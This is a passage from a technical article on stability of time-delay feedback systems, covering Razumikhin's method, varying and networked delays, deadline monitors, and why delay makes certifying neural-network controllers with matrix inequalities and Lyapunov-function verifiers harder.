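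*Necessary and sufficient stability condition for time-delay systems arising from Legendre approximation* (2022) gives a more practical exact test. It builds a single matrix from the complete functional and checks whether that matrix is positive definite, with no search for unknowns. The test determines the largest stable delay of two example systems to within 0.001. For a linear loop with known matrices and one constant delay, though, the phase sweep described earlier also gives the critical delay, so the extra work of solving LMIs is justified mainly when the sweep can't be used. *Wirtinger-based Exponential Stability for Time-Delay Systems* (2017) lists several such uses of functionals, including guaranteeing decay rates, handling uncertain models and designing controllers.

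### Razumikhin's theorem

Razumikhin's method avoids functionals altogether. It uses an ordinary energy V(x) of the present state, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Suppose there is a number c > 1 such that

dV/dt ≤ −w(x(t)) whenever V(x(s)) ≤ c V(x(t)) for every s from t−τ to t,

where w is continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Then the target is asymptotically stable. If V also grows without limit far from the target, trajectories from every starting history tend to it. (The general theorem allows the factor c to depend on V.)

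The energy may rise for a while, as the drone's does just after it crosses the mark. Let M be the largest energy in the last τ seconds. If the present energy is above M/c, no past energy exceeds c times the present one, so the condition applies and the energy falls. The energy therefore can't climb back to M, and it must drop to M/c within a finite time and stay at or below that level. Once all the energies in the last τ seconds are at or below M/c, the same argument applies with M/c in place of M. Repeating it shows that the energy tends to zero.

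Now take the loop x'(t) = −a x(t) + b x(t−τ), with a > 0, and let V = x². Its derivative is

dV/dt = −2a x(t)² + 2b x(t) x(t−τ).

When the condition applies, |x(t−τ)| is at most √c |x(t)|, so dV/dt is at most −2(a − √c |b|) x(t)². If |b| < a, we can choose c slightly above 1 so that a − √c |b| is positive, and the loop is then stable for every delay. The delay τ doesn't enter the calculation because the condition limits the size of the delayed state regardless of its age. The simplest Krasovskii functional gives the same region, |b| < a.

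The argument also yields a decay rate. Suppose |x(t)| e^(γt) reaches a new maximum at time t. Then |x(t−τ)| is at most e^(γτ)|x(t)|, so |x| falls at a relative rate of at least a − |b|e^(γτ). If this rate exceeds γ, the maximum can't grow, and every solution decays at least as fast as e^(−γt). For a = 3, b = 0.5 and τ = 10 s, this gives a decay rate of about 0.17 per second, which matches the slowest root.

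A delay-dependent result requires the integral identity again. Substituting the drone's equation into the identity gives

x'(t) = −k x(t) − k² ∫ x(s−τ) ds,

with s running from t−τ to t. The right-hand side now reaches back 2τ seconds, so we apply the theorem to a window of that length. When no past state in the window is larger than √c |x(t)|, the integral is at most τ√c |x(t)|, and dV/dt is at most −2k(1 − √c kτ) x(t)². This proves stability for kτ < 1, no better than the small-gain theorem and well short of Jensen's 1.414. In the benchmark, the equation for the second state, taken alone, shows a bigger difference: the same argument proves stability only for delays below 1, whereas Jensen's inequality reaches 4.472.

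With several states and V = xᵀPx, the delay-independent version of the condition holds if, for some number α > 0, the matrix

[A0ᵀP + PA0 + αP, PA1; A1ᵀP, −αP]

is negative definite. This is the Krasovskii LMI with S restricted to αP, so for constant delays it can never certify more. It can certify less. Consider two machines that have nothing to do with each other:

x₁'(t) = −x₁(t) + 0.5x₁(t−τ)

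x₂'(t) = −10x₂(t) + 8x₂(t−τ).

Both machines are stable for every delay. But the condition for the first requires α between 0.13 and 1.87, and the condition for the second requires α between 4 and 16, so no single α satisfies both. A Krasovskii functional can instead weight the two histories differently.

In return, Razumikhin's method has fewer unknowns. For 100 states, P has 5,050, compared with 15,150 for the functional with Jensen's inequality and 90,300 for order 3 of the Bessel–Legendre conditions. Razumikhin's method does require a search over α as well, because α multiplies P and so makes the condition nonlinear in the unknowns. Another advantage is that a Razumikhin energy depends only on the present state, so its level sets are regions of the state space and are easier to compare with the region where a bound on a nonlinear controller holds. At least one certificate for neural-network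 controllers in discrete time builds on Razumikhin's method.

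## What changes when the delay varies?

A certificate for constant delays covers every fixed value of τ up to its bound, but not a delay that moves between those values. Louisell (2001), in *Delay Differential Systems with Time-Varying Delay*, shows with a one-state loop how much this matters:

x'(t) = −x(t) − 1.5x(t−τ(t)).

By the formula for one state, the critical delay is about 2.058, so the loop is stable at every constant delay from 0 to 2. Now suppose a sensor measures x every T seconds and the controller holds each measurement until the next one arrives. The delay climbs from 0 to T, drops to 0 and climbs again. If x_k is the latest measurement, the loop obeys x' = −x − 1.5x_k until the next one, and the state moves towards −1.5x_k. After T seconds it has reached

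x_next = (2.5e^(−T) − 1.5) x_k.

With T = 2 the factor is −1.16, so at each measurement the state is on the other side of the target and 16% farther away than at the previous one. The loop diverges for every T between ln 5 (about 1.61) and 2.05, although it would be stable if the delay stayed constant at any of the values it takes. Louisell proves that the loop still diverges when short, steep ramps replace the sudden drops in the delay.

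The characteristic equation does not reveal this because its solutions e^(st) solve the loop's equation only while the delay stays fixed. It can also wrongly predict instability when the delay varies. Louisell's loop x''(t) − 2x'(t−τ) + x(t) = 0 is unstable at every constant delay, but a sawtooth delay can stabilise it, for example if the controller renews its measurement every 5.8 s.

### Three limits for the drone

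The stability limit of the drone's loop, x'(t) = −k x(t−τ(t)), depends on how the delay varies. For a constant delay, kτ must stay below π/2.

With held measurements, the drone flies at the constant velocity −k x_k for T seconds, so

x_next = (1 − kT) x_k.

The offset shrinks exactly when 1 − kT lies between −1 and 1, that is, when kT is below 2. The periods may vary, as long as they all stay below some fixed value less than 2/k. With k = 5 per second, the drone tolerates measurements up to 0.4 s old if they age in this way, but only 0.31 s of constant delay.

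If the delay may vary arbitrarily between 0 and τ_max, the limit is kτ_max < 3/2, a theorem of Anatolii Myshkis. Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk, in *Yorke and Wright 3/2-stability theorems from a unified point of view*, prove it by bounding each swing in terms of the one before. Suppose the drone has recently stayed within a distance M of the mark and now crosses it. Its speed has never exceeded kM, so w seconds before the crossing it was at most kMw from the mark, and never more than M. After the crossing it can move away for at most τ_max seconds, because by then every usable measurement comes from the far side. Until then, the oldest usable measurement does the most harm. Adding up the speeds that these measurements can cause gives an overshoot of at most

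∫ k min(M, kMw) dw = (kτ_max − 1/2) M,

with w running from 0 to τ_max (and kτ_max at least 1). The overshoot is smaller than M exactly when kτ_max < 3/2.

At the limit, one pattern of delay keeps the drone swinging forever. Suppose k = 5, τ_max = 0.3 s, and the drone starts 1 m from the mark. The controller uses its first measurement for 0.3 s, which takes the drone 0.5 m past the mark. For the next 0.2 s the delay stays at 0.3 s, so the controller uses the measurements taken during the approach, which fall from 1 m to zero, and the drone flies another 0.5 m, ending 1 m past the mark. The controller then takes a fresh measurement, and the motion repeats in the opposite direction. The delay averages only 0.21 s over this cycle, yet the drone would settle if the delay were constant at 0.3 s, so neither the maximum delay nor the average is enough to determine stability.

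A loop does not always tolerate a larger delay with held measurements than with a constant delay. *A global stability criterion for scalar functional differential equations*, by Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk, gives the exact limit on arbitrarily varying delay for loops with their own damping. For Louisell's loop, this limit is about 1.54. The table gives the largest permitted delay for both loops, with k = 1 for the drone.

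| Pattern of delay | Drone | Louisell's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Held measurement (sawtooth) | 2 | 1.61 |
| Arbitrary | 1.5 | 1.54 |

James Yorke extended the 3/2 theorem to nonlinear feedback in 1970. Suppose the drone's velocity command is Φ(y), where Φ is continuous, always points back towards the mark and never exceeds k|y| in size. The drone settles from every starting history if kτ_max < 3/2. A small network such as Φ(y) = −2.5 tanh(2y) meets these conditions with k = 5, so it has a certificate for every delay pattern that stays below 0.3 s. The proof depends on the system having a single state, and most machines have more than one.

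### Sampled and networked loops as delayed loops

Larger loops need energy arguments. Fridman and Selivanov treat a held measurement as having a varying delay, τ(t) = t − t_k, where t_k is the time of the latest measurement, and then look for a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional to prove stability. Tracking the state only at sampling times would be simpler, but it would miss what happens between them, which matters most in nonlinear or disturbed loops.

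For arbitrarily varying delay and k = 1, the simple LMI mentioned earlier reaches 0.99, and two refinements that they list reach 1.33 and 1.40. No such method can certify held measurements beyond 1.5, because it also has to cover the worst pattern. A functional that uses the sawtooth shape can do better. One choice is

V = x(t)² + (t_next − t) ∫ x'(s)² ds,

where the integral runs from the latest measurement to t, and t_next is the time of the next measurement. The second term is zero just after each measurement and again just before the next, so V never jumps. In between, the velocity has a constant value v = −k x_k. After s seconds the offset is x = −v/k + sv and the second term is (T − s)s v², which gives

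dV/dt = 2xv + (T − 2s)v² = (T − 2/k) v².

This is negative exactly when kT < 2, so here the energy argument loses nothing. The general LMIs built on this term reach 1.99.

A network adds transmission delays and lost packets. If successive measurements are at most h seconds apart, at most δ packets in a row get lost, and each transmission takes at most η seconds, the data in use are never older than

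τ_max = (1 + δ)h + η.

If a camera sends an image every 50 ms over a link that takes at most 100 ms and loses at most two images in a row, then τ_max = 250 ms. For the drone with k = 5, the LMI method that reaches 0.99 certifies delays only up to 198 ms, but the one that reaches 1.33 certifies delays up to 266 ms, which is enough. If the link could lose three images in a row, τ_max would rise to 300 ms, where no certificate for arbitrary delay is possible. If N sensors take turns on one channel and no packets are lost, τ_max for each sensor is Nh + η.

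The formula applies even when transmissions take longer than the time between measurements, as long as the receiver discards any packet that arrives after a newer one.

### How fast the delay may change

Some certificates also limit the delay's rate of change, τ'. The reason shows up in the simplest Krasovskii functional, which integrates over the last τ(t) seconds. When the delay grows, the far end of this window moves forward more slowly than time does, so the integral sheds old energy at only 1 − τ' times the usual rate. For x'(t) = a x(t) + b x(t−τ(t)) with a < 0 and τ' ≤ d < 1, the condition |b| < |a| tightens to

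|b| < √(1 − d) |a|.

The loop with a = −3 and b = 0.5 still passes if the delay grows by up to 0.97 s per second. But while a controller holds a measurement, the delay grows by exactly 1 s per second, so the helpful term disappears and the proof fails for any nonzero b. The Razumikhin argument does not depend on how old the delayed state is, so its condition |b| < −a covers every bounded delay, however fast it varies.

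If the delay grows at a rate above 1, the controller goes back to older measurements. *Robustness assessment via stability radii in delay parameters* (Michiels, Fridman and Niculescu, 2008) treats each delay as a known constant plus an error and uses a small-gain argument to bound the error. If the error can vary arbitrarily, the guaranteed margin shrinks by a factor of √(7/4), about 1.32. The factor disappears if the controller never returns to an older measurement, so discarding packets that arrive after newer ones makes the loop easier to certify. *An Improved Stability Method for Linear Systems with Fast-Varying Delays* (Shustin and Fridman) covers the cases in between with a bound that grows continuously with the permitted rate.

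These margins can be conservative. In one three-state example with delays of 0.05 and 0.2, Michiels and colleagues prove stability for time-varying errors of up to 0.0074 in the first delay and twice that in the second. For constant errors, the proven bound rises to 0.0098, but the true limit is 0.0246.

Louisell proves that a loop that is stable at every constant delay in a closed range stays stable when the delay varies within that range, provided that the delay's rate of change and average speed of change are both low enough. However, Louisell notes that the threshold for the average speed is impractical to calculate. LMIs are more useful in practice, and *Stability of linear systems with time-varying delays using Bessel-Legendre inequalities* extends the Legendre hierarchy to varying delays with conditions that depend on both the delay and its rate of change.

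### Intrinsic stability

Some systems are stable however large the delay is and however fast it changes, as long as it stays bounded. In *Intrinsic Stability*, Reber and Webb (2019) study networks that update in discrete steps. Each entry of their matrix A is the greatest influence, in absolute value, that one element can have on another in one step. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the network is intrinsically stable and settles from every starting state under any bounded delays, even random ones that differ from link to link.

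*Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* carries this over to continuous time and extends the earlier absolute-value test for linear loops to nonlinear systems. For a system x' = f(x(t), x(t−τ₁(t)), …, x(t−τ_r(t))), one builds a matrix M0 from the derivatives of f with respect to the present state. Each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value that the derivative takes anywhere, and each diagonal entry is the largest value with its sign kept. The matrices M1 to M_r contain the largest absolute values of the derivatives with respect to the delayed states. If

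M0 + M1 + … + M_r is Hurwitz,

every solution tends exponentially to the same equilibrium, for all continuous bounded delays and also for sawtooth delays.

One example is x'(t) = A x(t) + sin(B x(t−τ(t))), with A = [−4, 0; −1, −1], B = [−1, 1; 1, 0] and the sine applied to each entry. The slope of the sine never exceeds 1, so M1 is the matrix of absolute values of B, and

M0 + M1 = [−3, 1; 2, −1].

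The eigenvalues are −2 ± √3, both negative, so the system is stable for every bounded delay. The theorem also guarantees a decay rate, which here is about 0.27 per second without delay but only 0.08 per second if the delay can reach 2 s.

The proof first compares the distance between any two solutions with a linear positive system built from M0 to M_r. It then approximates the varying delay by many short sawtooth pieces. Over each piece, the positive system acts as a matrix on a list of stored states, so a varying delay becomes a sequence of matrices in an unpredictable order. In general, a product of matrices can grow even if each matrix alone would eventually shrink every signal, which is how Louisell's loop diverges. But for nonnegative matrices, the worst single matrix in a slightly larger collection bounds the growth of every such product. Isospectral reduction then shrinks that large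 matrix to the size of the original system while keeping its spectral radius. *Delay-independent stability in monotone systems* (Devane and Lestas, 2015) uses a related idea for nonlinear systems in which a larger starting state never leads to a smaller later one. For these systems, properties of the undelayed system can guarantee stability under any bounded varying delay.

The test guarantees exponential decay only if the delay is bounded. The equation x'(t) = −x(t) + 0.5x(t−τ(t)) passes the test, but with a suitable delay that grows without bound, it has the solution e^(−√t), which decays more slowly than any exponential.

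The test is conservative because its absolute values count every delayed influence as harmful, including the controller's corrections. For the drone, M0 is 0 and M1 is k, so the sum is positive and the test fails for every gain. More generally, a loop passes only if the machine would still be stable with every delayed correction reversed. A network can pass if its slopes are small compared with the machine's own damping, but no controller can pass if the machine depends on its delayed commands for stability.

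Some systems that fail the test can indeed be destabilised by delay. The continuous-time study includes a failing two-state system whose linear approximation contains Louisell's loop. It is stable at each constant delay up to 2, but a delay that follows a sawtooth between 0 and 2 destabilises it. Reber and Webb describe two artificial neurons that settle without delay (in their linear approximation, deviations shrink by 4% per step) but fail the test with a spectral radius of 1.35. Delays of one to three steps make them oscillate indefinitely.

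### Making the bound true in service

A loop that fails this test needs an upper limit on its delay. The limit has to include the longest time the camera, computer, link and actuator can take, plus the time the actuator holds each command.

The longest inference time measured in a test is only a lower bound on the worst case. A feedforward network performs the same operations for every input, so its running time varies mostly with other programs, memory traffic and the processor's temperature. Reserving a processor for the network and limiting what else can run makes the time more predictable. A model that generates a variable number of tokens has no worst-case time until the engineer caps that number.

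For packet loss, the engineer has to justify δ, the largest number of consecutive losses. If a link loses 1% of its packets independently, three in a row are lost about once per million packets, or once every 14 hours at 20 packets per second. Losses on real links also tend to come in bursts, which makes long runs more frequent. A radio link can't guarantee a small δ, so the loop needs a fallback for when more than δ consecutive packets are lost.

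Time stamps give the age of a measurement only if the clocks agree. If the sensor's clock runs 20 ms ahead of the actuator's, data that are 120 ms old appear 100 ms old, so the designer has to subtract the largest possible clock error from the permitted age. Using a single clock avoids the problem. The machine stamps each measurement, the remote computer copies the stamp into its command, and the machine compares the stamp with its own clock when the command arrives.

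### Buffering to a constant delay

With time stamps, the machine can also make a varying delay constant by holding each command in a buffer until the measurement it was computed from is as old as the longest expected delay.

How much a buffer that makes the delay constant helps depends on the loop. For the drone, it raises the delay limit only from 1.5/k to about 1.57/k. For Louisell's loop, it raises the limit from 1.54 to 2.06, so turning a delay that varies between 0 and 2 into a constant 2 can stabilize an unstable loop by making most of its data older.

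Buffering doesn't remove the sawtooth caused by sampling. If the buffer delays every measurement by d whole sampling periods, the drone obeys

x(j+1) = x(j) − kT x(j−d),

where j counts the samples. The limit on kT is 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1 and 0.618 for d = 2. The data in use reach an age of (d + 1)T, so their permitted ages are 2/k, 2/k and 1.85/k. With more and shorter periods, the permitted age approaches the 1.57/k of a constant delay.

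A predictor also works well when the delay is known and constant. For long delays, Fridman and Selivanov describe a chain of subpredictors, each of which predicts only a fraction of the delay ahead of the next, so the correction inside each one has to handle only that fraction. For x' = x + u, a single subpredictor works only for delays below 1 s, so a delay of 3 s requires at least four subpredictors.

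### Deadline monitors

Packets will sometimes arrive too late even for a large buffer. A deadline monitor tracks the age of the data behind the current command and switches to a fallback controller before that age exceeds τ_max. The monitor has to run on the machine itself, with its own timer, so it still works when the link or the main computer fails.

Suppose the drone (k = 5) has just measured an offset of 1 m when its link fails. Without a monitor, it keeps flying at 5 m/s. With a monitor that commands zero velocity once the data are 0.3 s old, it is 0.5 m past the mark when it starts to brake, and it travels further before it stops. The monitor must act early enough to leave room for braking, so its deadline may have to be shorter than the delay bound from the stability proof.

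Zero velocity is a good fallback only because the drone stays where it stops. For x' = x + u, any offset grows under a zero command, so the fallback needs a fast onboard sensor and a control law that stabilises the machine without the network. It must also recover the machine from every state the main controller might leave it in, where the state includes its speed and any commands still on their way to the motors.

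Switching back from the fallback controller needs a separate stability proof, because two controllers that each keep the loop stable on their own can make it unstable if the machine keeps alternating between them. Louisell's loop similarly becomes unstable when its delay varies among values that are each harmless when held constant. One remedy is to find a single energy function that decreases under both controllers. Another is to keep using the fallback until the state is close to the target and fresh data have arrived on time for a set period.

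## Why does delay make a neural controller harder to verify?

Buffers and deadline monitors can keep the delay below τ_max, but someone still has to prove that the loop, including the network, is stable for delays up to τ_max. There are two main ways to prove stability for small machines without delay, and delay complicates both. One bounds the network and solves a matrix inequality, and the other trains an energy function and checks it with a search program.

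### Bounding the network

A trained network is too complicated to put into an LMI directly. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) keeps the network's weights, which are linear, and replaces only the curve in each neuron with a sector bound, a pair of straight lines between which the curve must lie. For example, tanh(v) lies between 0 and v for positive v, so the lines have slopes 0 and 1. If |v| never exceeds 2, the lower slope can be raised to tanh(2)/2, or about 0.48.

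The narrower bound can decide whether a proof exists. Suppose the drone updates its command every 0.1 s without delay, using the small network Φ(y) = −2.5 tanh(2y). Then

x(j+1) = x(j) − 0.25w, with w = tanh(2x(j)),

and the energy V = x² changes in one step by −0.5xw + 0.0625w². With slopes from 0 to 1, the bound permits w = 0, a controller that does nothing, so V need not fall. If the drone stays within 1 m of the mark, w lies between 0.964x and 2x, which means that

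(w − 0.964x)(2x − w) ≥ 0.

Adding 0.2 times this expression to the change in V gives about −0.386x² + 0.093xw − 0.138w², which is negative unless x and w are both zero. The added term is never negative, so V must fall. Since V falls, the drone stays within 1 m, where the bound holds.

For a full network, each neuron contributes one such inequality with its own multiplier, and an LMI solver searches for the multipliers together with a matrix P. The engineer first chooses a range for the inputs to the first layer, then works out the range for each later layer. A second LMI keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the chosen range. If both LMIs have a solution, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid tends to the target, so the ellipsoid is part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles.

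Yin and colleagues extend this to machines that are nonlinear or not exactly known, using integral quadratic constraints (IQCs). An IQC is a quadratic inequality that the inputs and outputs of a hard-to-model block satisfy when summed over time, sometimes after passing through a filter with memory. The block can be a delay, but neither of their examples includes one. The examples are a pendulum with two states and a car with four, each controlled by a network with 64 neurons.

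### Training an energy function and checking it

The other approach, which also works for nonlinear machines, is to train a second network as the energy function V by penalising sampled states where V is not positive or does not decrease. Samples can miss a bad state, so a verifier then has to check the whole region. It usually does this by branch and bound, computing an upper bound on dV/dt over a box of states, accepting the box if the bound is negative, and otherwise splitting the box and checking each part.

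*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, requires checking that dV/dt is negative wherever V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) prove that if this condition holds and no trajectory can leave through the edge of the region, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. They leave out the innermost zone, where V < c₁, because a trained V is rarely exactly zero at the target.

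Their verifier took about 4 s on each two-state system, compared with between 2 minutes and 11 hours for an older solver. But the time rises steeply with the number of states. The table also includes results from Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026). In *Hyperlyve*, they use a V made of flat pieces and check each piece separately.

| Machine with a neural controller | States | What was proved | Time |
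|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 2 | stability | 11 s |
| Two-link robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | stability | 53 min |
| Pole on a cart (Li and colleagues) | 4 | convergence to a small set around the target | 21 h |
| Quadrotor in a plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | trajectories never leave one set | 58 h |
| Quadrotor in space (Li and colleagues) | 12 | nothing (a million simulated runs converged) | – |

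The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of states. Yarbrough and colleagues certified an epidemic model with ten states in 77 s, but the model has no controller. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, speed up the search by limiting how sharply V can curve, and their largest test system is a robot arm with eight states. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is again a planar quadrotor, but a small network replaces its equations of motion, so a proof applies to that network model and not to the quadrotor itself.

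Faster programs will shift these limits but probably can't remove them. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a V made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes V and is easy to check once found, but most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can always prove quickly that no bad state exists.

### The state grows with the delay

Suppose a machine has six states and two inputs, its controller acts 50 times a second, and the delay is 0.2 s, or ten steps. We can treat this as a system without delay by using a lifted state, which combines the present state with the stored values that still affect the future. Storing the last ten states gives 6 × 11 = 66 dimensions. If the network has no memory and the delay is constant, we only need to store the ten commands that have not yet taken effect, which gives 6 + 2 × 10 = 26 dimensions.

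| | No delay | Commands stored | States stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 6 | 26 | 66 |
| Points in a grid with 10 values per dimension | 10⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10⁶⁶ |
| Boxes after halving every dimension once | 64 | 67 million | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

At a billion points per second, the first grid takes a millisecond and the second about three billion years. Branch and bound does better than a grid because it splits only the boxes it can't settle, but Wei and colleagues proved that its worst-case number of boxes is still proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions and δ is the accuracy of the check. Making the check twice as accurate can therefore multiply the work by 2ⁿ, the number in the last row. If the verifier also uses the slope of the function at the centre of each box, its error shrinks with the square of the box's width. This reduces the factor to about 2^(n/2), which is 8 without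 delay but still 8,192 with 26 dimensions.

Even a short delay matters at current problem sizes. A pendulum with two states and one input becomes a four-dimensional problem with a delay of two steps, and the four-state machines above took between 53 minutes and 21 hours. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies groups of vehicles, drones and power converters that receive each other's states late. Checking every history in the domain exceeded the program's five-hour limit in every test, even when the longest delay was one step. The paper therefore checks only histories that the system can reach.

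This growth is unavoidable in principle for a search that treats the lifted system as an arbitrary nonlinear system. But the lifted system has a specific structure, since most of its entries just move one place along the queue at each step. In the linear case, the phase sweep uses this structure to work with matrices of the original size, however long the delay, but neural-network verifiers have no equivalent method yet.

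A less precise check needs less computation. It treats the command being applied as the command the network would give for the present state, plus an error. If we can bound how far the state moves during the delay, we can bound the error too. The search then covers eight dimensions, six for the state and two for the error, whether the delay is ten steps or a hundred. The check loses precision because it must also allow for errors that no real history could produce.

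### The delay line in the matrix inequality

The IQC method avoids the exponential growth because it doesn't search a grid. But it still needs a description of the delay, and the most direct one is a filter that stores the delayed signals and passes them along step by step. Montazeri and Siami built a version of Yin and colleagues' method with such a filter to compare with their own.

Their filter stores both the states and the commands, so a delay of d steps adds d(n + m) entries for a machine with n states and m inputs. In our example, this adds 80 entries and brings the extended state to 86. The matrix P then has 3,741 unknowns, compared with 21 without delay. The network adds a row and a multiplier for each neuron. By Montazeri and Siami's count, each uncertain parameter of the machine adds another n² rows, or 36 here. Updating the controller twice as often doubles d for the same physical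 delay and roughly quadruples the number of unknowns in P.

Uncertain parameters make verification computationally demanding even without delay. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) considers machines whose matrix entries are known only to within a range. Checking the LMI for every matrix in the range is NP-hard in general. Checking every combination of extreme values is enough, but with six states and two inputs there can be 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10¹⁴. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three conditions that take less computation to check, and prove that if one has a solution, all three do. These conditions can fail to certify some stable loops.

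The filter is built for a particular delay d, so a solution for ten steps doesn't certify a delay of nine. Covering constant delays from zero to ten steps requires solving eleven separate problems. In Montazeri and Siami's tests, the method found a certificate for a delay of 0.07 s but none for 0.7 s. The step size also differed, so both delays were seven steps long and the matrices were the same size. Matrix size therefore can't explain the failure.

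The inequality printed by Montazeri and Siami also contains an error. It gives the delay constraint a positive weight, which makes the left side positive whenever only the delayed signal is nonzero, so the inequality can't have a solution. A negative weight fixes this, and it is just as valid because the filter's output equals the delayed signal exactly. Their program presumably does something similar, since they report one successful certificate.

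These are limits of present tools. The matrices grow only in proportion to the delay, and the method doesn't have to store the delay line. It can instead use an IQC that bounds the difference between the present and the delayed signal, as in the small-gain argument. The size of the problem then doesn't depend on the delay, and one solution covers every delay up to the bound. The IQC method in the two-state benchmark works this way, and it came close to the true limit with few unknowns. Alternatively, one can keep the longest delay line and require a single P to work for every d. This also covers delays that change at every step, but a common P is harder to find.

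### The whole history has to stay in the region

A sector bound holds only for a range of network inputs. Without delay, the network's input is the present state, and the falling energy keeps that state in range. With delay, the input is a past state, so the starting history must be in range as well. The present energy may also rise for a while, so its starting value no longer limits how far the state can move.

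The region of attraction therefore becomes a set of histories, because the same present state can be safe after one history and unsafe after another. Take the unstable machine x' = x + u with the network −2.5 tanh(2y) and a delay of 0.25 s, and suppose a gust moves it to 1.8. If it had been at rest at its target, it drifts to 2.31 before the first correction arrives, and then returns. If it had been held at −1, the controller acts on the old measurements and pushes it the wrong way for 0.25 s. It then reaches 3.0, beyond the 2.5 that the strongest command can counter.

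Yin and colleagues' certificate covers only histories like the first, because their theorem assumes that the filter's memory is zero at the start. For a delay line, this means that the machine was at its target until time zero. Montazeri and Siami's version also covers other histories, because the level sets of its energy function include the stored signals. A loop whose history starts in a small enough level set stays in that set. Montazeri and Siami don't calculate how large such a set can be.

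Lyapunov–Krasovskii functionals also give regions of histories, but these can be hard to use because the limits they guarantee can be loose. The functional found earlier for the linear drone, with p = 0.2, q = 0.8 and r = 1, proves stability at k = 5 per second and τ = 0.25 s. If the drone has been hovering steadily 1 m from the mark, the functional starts at 0.4. It never increases and always contains the term 0.2x², so the drone stays within √(0.4/0.2), or 1.41 m, of the mark. If a gust instead carried the drone from the mark to the same spot in 0.05 s, the functional starts at 1.34, because it includes recent velocities, and the guaranteed limit becomes 2.6 m. In both cases the drone actually stays within 1 m. A proof of this kind for a network would need a sector bound that holds well beyond the distances the drone reaches.

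In a system with delay, a region of attraction consists of histories, whichever tool is used. How much of the region a proof can cover does depend on the tool. It helps to assume as little variety in the starting histories as the application allows, for example by starting every flight from a hover. A network with a useful sector bound for all inputs would avoid the problem, but such a bound is impossible if the commands are limited and the machine is unstable.

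### Two kinds of slack in one inequality

A larger region also loosens the bound on the network. Yin and colleagues point out that, in loops without delay, a narrower input range tightens the sector bounds but limits the certified region. Delay makes this trade-off worse because the proof is itself conservative. Even with a linear controller, for example, using Jensen's inequality lowers the drone's delay bound from 0.314 s to 0.283 s.

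The two losses can be calculated together for the drone with the network −2.5 tanh(2y). Within a distance r of the mark, the network acts like a gain that may vary between 2.5 tanh(2r)/r and 5. The table gives the largest delay for which the functional with Jensen's inequality proves stability when the gain can take any value in that range.

| Distance within which the sector bound holds | Gain between | Certified delay up to |
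|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 5 and 5 | 0.283 s |
| 1 m | 2.41 and 5 | 0.269 s |
| 2.5 m | 1 and 5 | 0.252 s |
| 5 m | 0.5 and 5 | 0.239 s |
| Unlimited | 0 and 5 | 0.200 s |

At a delay of 0.26 s and a distance of 2.5 m, Jensen's inequality and the sector bound together prevent a proof, even though Yorke's theorem guarantees that this drone settles from every history for delays up to 0.3 s. Either approximation alone would still allow a proof. Jensen's inequality is accurate enough with a linear gain of 5, and the sector bound is accurate enough at any distance when there is no delay.

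The bound on the network becomes looser as neurons are added. Calculating the ranges layer by layer assumes that all the neurons in a layer can take their worst values at once, though there may be no single input that causes this. A sector bound also treats a neuron's output at each step separately, so it allows the neuron's activation function to change from one step to the next.

Both kinds of slack come from the limits of present tools. Higher-order Bessel–Legendre inequalities remove most of the slack from the delay in linear loops, but they introduce more unknowns. To reduce the slack from the network, Yin and colleagues add constraints that link each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next. In their car example, these constraints enlarged the volume of the certified ellipsoid by about 85% and raised the largest usable input range for the first layer from 0.67 to 1.4. But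 they add one state per neuron to the matrix inequality, 64 in this case, beyond any that the delay line adds.

### A zero-delay certificate contains no delay bound

A stability certificate for the loop without delay doesn't establish how much delay the loop tolerates. For the drone, V = x² proves stability without delay at every gain k, but the critical delay is π/(2k), so even a small delay can destabilise the loop if k is large enough. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that the usual argument for networks of machines without delay fails when there is delay, because each machine then responds to past states of its neighbours.

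Certifying a controller against other errors doesn't certify it against delay. Yin and colleagues certified their car against actuator errors of up to 10% of the command at every frequency. A delay of τ seconds changes a command that oscillates at ω radians per second by a fraction 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which can be as large as 200%. With a delay of 0.02 s, one step of their controller, the change exceeds 10% above about 5 radians per second, which is less than one oscillation per second. Their certificate therefore doesn't cover even one step of delay.

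A delay bound can be derived from a zero-delay certificate if some further numbers are known. Suppose that, without delay,

- V falls at a rate of at least α|x|²,
- the gradient of V is at most β|x|,
- a change in the command changes x' by at most b times as much,
- the network's slope is at most ℓ.

Suppose also that the machine's speed never exceeds σ times the largest recent |x|. In τ seconds the state moves by at most στ times that value, so the late command changes dV/dt by at most βbℓστ|x| times the largest recent |x|. For V = |x|², Razumikhin's condition lets us assume that the recent states are hardly larger than the present one, and the loop is stable if

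τ < α/(βbℓσ).

For the linear drone, α = 2k, β = 2, b = 1 and ℓ = σ = k. This gives τ < 1/k, the same as the small-gain bound. Other choices of V give a smaller bound, depending on how elongated the level sets are. So a smooth loop with such a certificate always tolerates some delay, and the missing delay bound can be calculated. The bound can be very small, though, because the calculation multiplies several worst-case values.

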